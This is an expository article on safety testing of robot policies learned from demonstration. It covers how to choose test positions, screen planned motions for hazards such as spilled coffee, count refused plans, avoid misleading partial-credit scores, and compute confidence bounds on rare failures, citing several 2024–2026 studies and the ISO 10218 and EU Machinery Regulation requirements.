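Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, advise teams to define success in detail before testing. The designer should write the definition and somebody else should apply it, which exposes gaps in the wording. When three of the paper's authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

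Hazards need equally exact definitions. *PACT* (2026) counts an object as toppled if it tilts by more than 60° while the gripper isn't touching it. This is easy to measure, but a full cup can spill long before it reaches 60°, so the limit has to suit the object. For a task involving a cup of coffee, hazards might include any liquid outside the cup, any contact between the arm and a person, and any contact with an object other than the cup.

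The plan should also fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing positions. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend this because their statistics assume that no run influences another and that conditions stay the same. A team breaks these assumptions if it keeps testing until the results look good, or if the daylight fades during the tests.

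Conditions can also change between sessions and affect the results without anyone noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from four starting conditions, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After they reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same four conditions. If nothing relevant had changed, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been at most about 1 in 4,400. Repeating a few familiar positions at the start of each session would be a quick way to catch such a change.

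### Why the teacher should not choose the positions alone

The person who taught the motion may seem the natural choice to pick the test positions. Two experiments by Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, suggest otherwise. Let $B$ be the set of situations the robot should handle, and $R$ the set of motions it can produce after $m$ demonstrations. Their measures of coverage and efficiency are

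$$\varepsilon=\frac{|R\cap B|}{|B|},\qquad \eta=\frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

In practice, coverage $\varepsilon$ is the share of test situations for which the software produces an acceptable path. If the robot can pick 80 of 100 plants after four demonstrations, its coverage is 80% and the teacher's efficiency $\eta$ is 20%.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small arm through a flat maze with two obstacles. The software planned a path from each of 140 points in the start zone, then checked whether each one reached the goal without touching an obstacle or leaving the maze. Without feedback, the teachers' median efficiency was 7.6%. It was 13.4% when they could see all 140 paths after each demonstration, with good ones in green and bad ones in red. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next gave 14.0%, which was not significantly better. The paper doesn't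 mention varying the order of the three conditions, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In the second experiment, 36 people from a horticultural business taught the robot the plant-tray task described earlier. Each person taught it three times. There were four groups of nine, which differed in which test runs they saw while teaching.

| Test runs the teacher saw | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants left uncovered |
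|---|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Four corners and the centre | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Teachers who chose their own tests did little better than teachers who saw no tests. Testing at five preset positions helped much more, probably because it showed how the robot behaved across the whole tray. Repeating the last demonstration was the only condition in which nobody demonstrated the wrong plant by mistake.

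Efficiency with feedback was about 76% higher than the original median in the maze, and about 68% higher than the average of the other three groups on the tray. Sena and Howard describe these improvements as about 180% and 169%, but those figures are ratios of the efficiency with feedback to each baseline.

The last column of the table further complicates the result. Each group produced 27 sets of demonstrations for a tray of 100 plants, so the group with preset tests left about 31% of plants uncovered, compared with 18% for the group that chose its own tests. Using few demonstrations raises a teacher's efficiency score, even if the teacher stops too soon.

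Sena and Howard suggest that the teachers with preset tests either ran out of time or thought they had shown enough. Each test run took about 25 seconds, so the five runs after every demonstration used about two minutes of a 15-minute session. Preset positions can guide a teacher, but five successful runs don't show that the robot can reach the other 95 plants. The software should plan paths to all 100 before anyone declares the teaching finished.

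### Using uncertainty to choose positions

Software can also suggest positions where its uncertainty is high. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?* (2025), Sakr, Zhang and colleagues used an augmented-reality display to direct novices to the positions with the highest entropy, their measure of uncertainty. After a few guided trials, the novices taught the original task and then a new one without guidance. Sakr and colleagues report that learning efficiency improved by up to 198% on the new task, and by 210% compared with an existing rule of thumb.

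Positions with high uncertainty are good candidates for testing as well as teaching. But some positions with low uncertainty should be tested too, because the motion can still be dangerous there, as in the earlier example where the cup's tilt grew with distance.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, model the test results. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations with objects in two diagonally opposite quarters of a table, then tested it on an 11 by 11 grid of positions across the whole table. They also varied the table's height and the camera's position. In 2,331 real-world runs over three tasks, the object's position affected performance most.

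The convex hull would be misleading here, as with the two wiped patches earlier. It covers three quarters of the table, so half of the area without demonstrations would count as familiar.

Liao and colleagues used their results to simulate a team limited to 100 runs. The software started with 30 random positions, fitted a model of the scores, and then repeatedly chose the position expected to be most informative. After 60 to 80 runs, the model was typically as accurate as one fitted to 100 random runs. This reduction is useful for a team that wants to map where the policy works.

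If software chooses the test positions non-randomly, the simple average of their scores is not a fair estimate of the success rate. An engineer would probably want a random sample from the intended range to estimate that rate, and a separate set of deliberately difficult positions to reveal hazards. The difficult set should include points just inside and just outside the edge of the demonstrated region, gaps between groups of demonstrations, and the farthest positions the robot might face. Combining the two sets would make the result depend on how many difficult positions the engineer chose.

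### Screening every plan

Software can compute plans without using the robot, so it can test a much finer grid of positions than the arm could. Sena and Howard tested plans on such a grid in both experiments. In the plant tray experiment, an acceptable path had to avoid the table and the robot's own body, close the gripper near the plant and open it near the bin.

For a cup of coffee, the screen could require the following at every moment $t$ of the plan:

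$$q_{\min}\le q(t)\le q_{\max},\qquad v(t)\le v_{\max},$$

$$d(t)\ge d_{\min}+e,\qquad \theta(t)+\arctan\frac{a(t)}{g}\le\theta_{\max}-m.$$

$q$ stands for the joint angles, $v$ for the speed of the hand and $d$ for the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle. The tracking error $e$ is how far the arm may stray from its plan. In the last condition, $\theta$ is the cup's tilt, $a$ is its sideways acceleration, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and $m$ is a margin for sloshing.

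The example cup from earlier spills at 14°. Suppose a plan tilts it by 6° while accelerating it sideways at 1 m/s², which makes the liquid's surface lean by another 5.8°. The total of 11.8° is below the spill limit, but the plan fails the screen because a 3° margin lowers the allowed total to 11°.

A test is more informative if it records how close each plan came to a limit as well as whether it passed. To measure this, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. It gives each run a score that is positive if the run obeyed the rule, and larger the further the run stayed from breaking it.

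In the drifting-tilt example, the planned tilt grew by 0.4° per centimetre. Ignoring acceleration, the plan is 10° short of spilling at 10 cm, 6° at 20 cm and 2° at 30 cm. All three plans would pass a simple check for spills, but the margin is shrinking at a rate that would lead to a spill beyond 35 cm.

### The first real runs

A plan that passes the screen can still be unsafe to execute, so the first runs should be slow, with nobody within the arm's reach and a supervisor at the emergency stop. If the arm follows the same path at half speed, every acceleration falls to a quarter.

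Slow runs test grip and clearance well, but they don't show how much the liquid will slosh at full speed. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² tilts the liquid's surface in an upright cup by 11.5°. Running the same motion at half speed reduces the acceleration to 0.5 m/s² and the tilt to 2.9°. The engineer should therefore raise the speed in stages and watch the liquid at each one.

Cold water is a better stand-in for coffee than rice because rice doesn't slosh. Water also weighs about the same as coffee, so the arm carries a realistic load. An empty cup would be safer for the first run, but its lower weight might hide a weak grip.

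When a camera-driven policy runs at half speed, the camera images change half as fast as they did in training. A clean slow run is therefore weaker evidence about what the policy will do at full speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that changing the control rate or the history of observations changes the system under test.

If a slow run produces a hazard that the screen missed, the engineer should correct the screen and rerun it on every plan. For example, a table 3 cm higher than in the model affects many positions besides the one where the arm hit it.

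### Counting refused plans

Suppose an engineer tests 20 positions. The screen rejects four plans, and the arm runs the other 16. It delivers the cup safely in 14 runs, stops short in one and spills in one.

| Outcome | Positions | Share of 20 positions | Share of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a hazard | 14 | 70% | 87.5% |
| Harmless failure | 1 | 5% | 6.25% |
| Hazard | 1 | 5% | 6.25% |
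| Refused plan | 4 | 20% | not run |

The success rate is 70% of positions but 87.5% of executions, and reporting only one of these numbers can mislead readers. If the screen had also refused the two plans that went wrong, the success rate per execution would have risen to 100% without any improvement in the policy, while the rate per position would have stayed at 70%.

The refused plans also need checking, because some may have been safe. If all four were dangerous, the policy proposed or caused a hazardous motion at five of the 20 positions, or 25%, which is about four times the hazard rate among the executions. A run that delivers the cup but knocks over a glass on the way belongs in the hazard row.

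*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for simulated household tasks. It records whether each run succeeded, whether it was safe, and whether the robot touched any relevant object. Before fine-tuning on these tasks, three policies looked safe in 78 to 83% of runs, but in half to four fifths of those runs the robot never touched a relevant object.

The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot touches something, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For π0.5, this was $0.41\times0.54=22\%$ before fine-tuning and $0.84\times0.21=18\%$ afterwards. For π0, the overall rate rose from 17% to 24% because the robot touched something in more runs, even though the violation rate in such runs fell. Similarly, a better policy whose plans the screen rarely refuses could cause more spills in total because the robot would act more often.

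Several 2026 benchmarks confirm that a successful run can still be hazardous, although each defines a hazard differently. In *ManiGuard*, 6 to 21% of the fine-tuned policies' successful runs broke a safety rule. In *SafeStage* (2026), 71% of successful runs did. *RoboPRO* (2026) found collision rates of 9 to 15% even in uncluttered scenes.

Testers also have to check each failed run individually before counting it as harmless, rather than assume that the robot merely stopped short. *SafeManip* (2026) found that when a situation arose in which a policy could break a rule, it was about 1.7 to 7 times more likely to do so in failed runs than in successful ones.

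### When partial credit hides danger

Graded scores can help a developer find where a task goes wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested one pancake policy that succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs but flipped the pancake in all 23. Their scoring sheet also included a question about whether the robot had collided with anything, but in a sample report on a different task, they explicitly did not count collisions as failures.

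A single graded score can make danger even harder to detect. In *Suturing Tasks Automation Based on Skills Learned From Demonstrations*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated surgical robot to move a needle through artificial tissue. They trained a dynamic movement primitive on a stitch at one place and tested it at eight places on two pieces of tissue. A complete stitch scored 1, a run that missed only the exit mark scored 0.8, one that missed the entry mark but followed a reasonable path scored 0.4, and any other failure scored 0.

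With demonstrations from experienced users, the average score was 0.915, which the abstract presents as about 91.5% generalisation. But the robot completed only 181 of 256 stitches (70.7%). If both figures describe the same runs, failed stitches scored 0.71 on average.

This scoring may be a reasonable measure of how much of the motion the robot had learned, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a run loses only 0.2 points when the needle comes out in the wrong place, which could injure a patient. A score of 0 is also unclear, because the needle could have torn the tissue or never reached it.

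Suppose one policy misses the exit mark slightly in every run, while another makes four perfect stitches out of five and tears the tissue in the fifth. Both have an average graded score of 0.8. An engineer can keep this score for development, but should report hazards and their severity separately.

### How many clean runs are enough?

If a robot has a probability $p$ of spilling in each independent run, its chance of completing $n$ runs without a spill is $(1-p)^n$. To find the 95% upper bound, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

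$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a robot completes ten test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 26%. A robot that spills one cup in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing such a test.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the spill rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The exact figure depends on the method. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a two-sided interval and a different formula, which give a range of 0 to 28% for an event that never occurs in ten trials. With either method, ten runs without a failure are not strong evidence of safety.

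Showing that the spill rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs, or 473 runs if the plan allows for one spill. Liao and colleagues needed about a minute per run, including resetting the scene, so 299 runs would take about five hours. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluations on real robots often consist of only 10 to 60 trials. Even 60 clean runs would show only that the spill rate is below about 5%.

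Large samples take much less effort when the hazards are visible in the plan. If the software draws 1,000 positions at random from the intended range and every plan passes the screen, the upper bound on the share of bad plans is 0.3%. The real runs then mainly test for hazards that are not visible in the plan, such as slipping and sloshing.

If a team requires 299 clean runs, it can stop at the first spill, because the robot has already failed the test. It can't then repeat the test until the robot passes. A robot with a true spill rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. After a real repair, the team should start a new count and report the earlier attempts.

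### Why trials at one position say little about another

All these calculations assume that each run starts from a position chosen independently at random, so they don't apply to repeated runs from the same position. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting conditions. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the conditions and mostly failed from a fourth. A team that tested only those first three would have seen no failures.

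In the extreme case where the position completely determines the outcome, fifty clean runs at five random positions, ten at each, contain no more information than five runs, one at each position. The upper bound on the share of bad positions is then 45%. Treating the 50 runs as independent would wrongly give 5.8%. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the outcome varies at one position.

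Test results at one position can help predict performance at nearby positions if performance changes gradually. Liao and colleagues assume in one of their models that the correlation between scores at two positions falls with the distance $d$ between them as $\exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. If $\ell$ is 10 cm, the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 5 cm but only 0.02 at 20 cm. Even 0.78 may be too high near an abrupt change, such as when turning a simulated bottle by 20° cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero.

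The overall spill rate can also be low when one part of the range is dangerous. If a tenth of the positions lie outside the demonstrated region, and the robot spills at 10% of those and nowhere else, the overall rate is 1%. The engineer should calculate a separate bound on the spill rate for positions inside the region, near its edge and outside it. With 100 runs in each group and no spills, each bound is 3%.

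A bound on the success rate holds only for the conditions that the team sampled. Vincent and colleagues tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when none of the other objects on the table were red, but in only 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. The 95% lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, so the first bound would have been badly misleading for a kitchen with two red cups.

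### Comparing policies with fewer runs

Newer methods reduce the number of real runs, particularly for comparing policies. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy under the usual statistical standards. Snyder and colleagues let a team check the results after every pair of trials and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Their score starts at 1 and changes by the rule

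$$X_n=X_{n-1}\bigl[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\bigr],$$

where each $r$ is a result between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses using only earlier trials. The team declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the team checks.

With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, for example, each trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5. Eight such trials in a row bring it to 25.6, so the team can stop. In tests on existing data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size comparisons. A team can give partial credit or score safety instead, with 1 for a run without a hazard and 0 for any other. Even if the test shows that the new policy is safer than the old one, the new policy may still spill too often.

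*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real runs with many simulated ones to estimate a policy's real performance with a confidence interval. This could help estimate ordinary success rates, but it is less promising for rare hazards, where small simulator errors matter a lot.

### Standards and law

Such a test can support a formal safety assessment but doesn't replace one. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has a 2025 edition in two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the surrounding workspace, so most risks of a particular learned motion fall under Part 2. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, such as a mobile robot that fetches things for someone at home. Both standards are based on identifying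 hazards and reducing their risks.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines, including foreseeable risks from behaviour that a machine is designed to develop after sale. An outside body must also assess certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour. These might include a spill filter that keeps learning, if people's safety depends on it.

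These rules do not appear to specify how many untrained positions a team must test or how far those positions should be from the demonstrations. The manufacturer or installer has to justify those choices in the risk assessment, using the editions of the rules in force when the robot goes into service.
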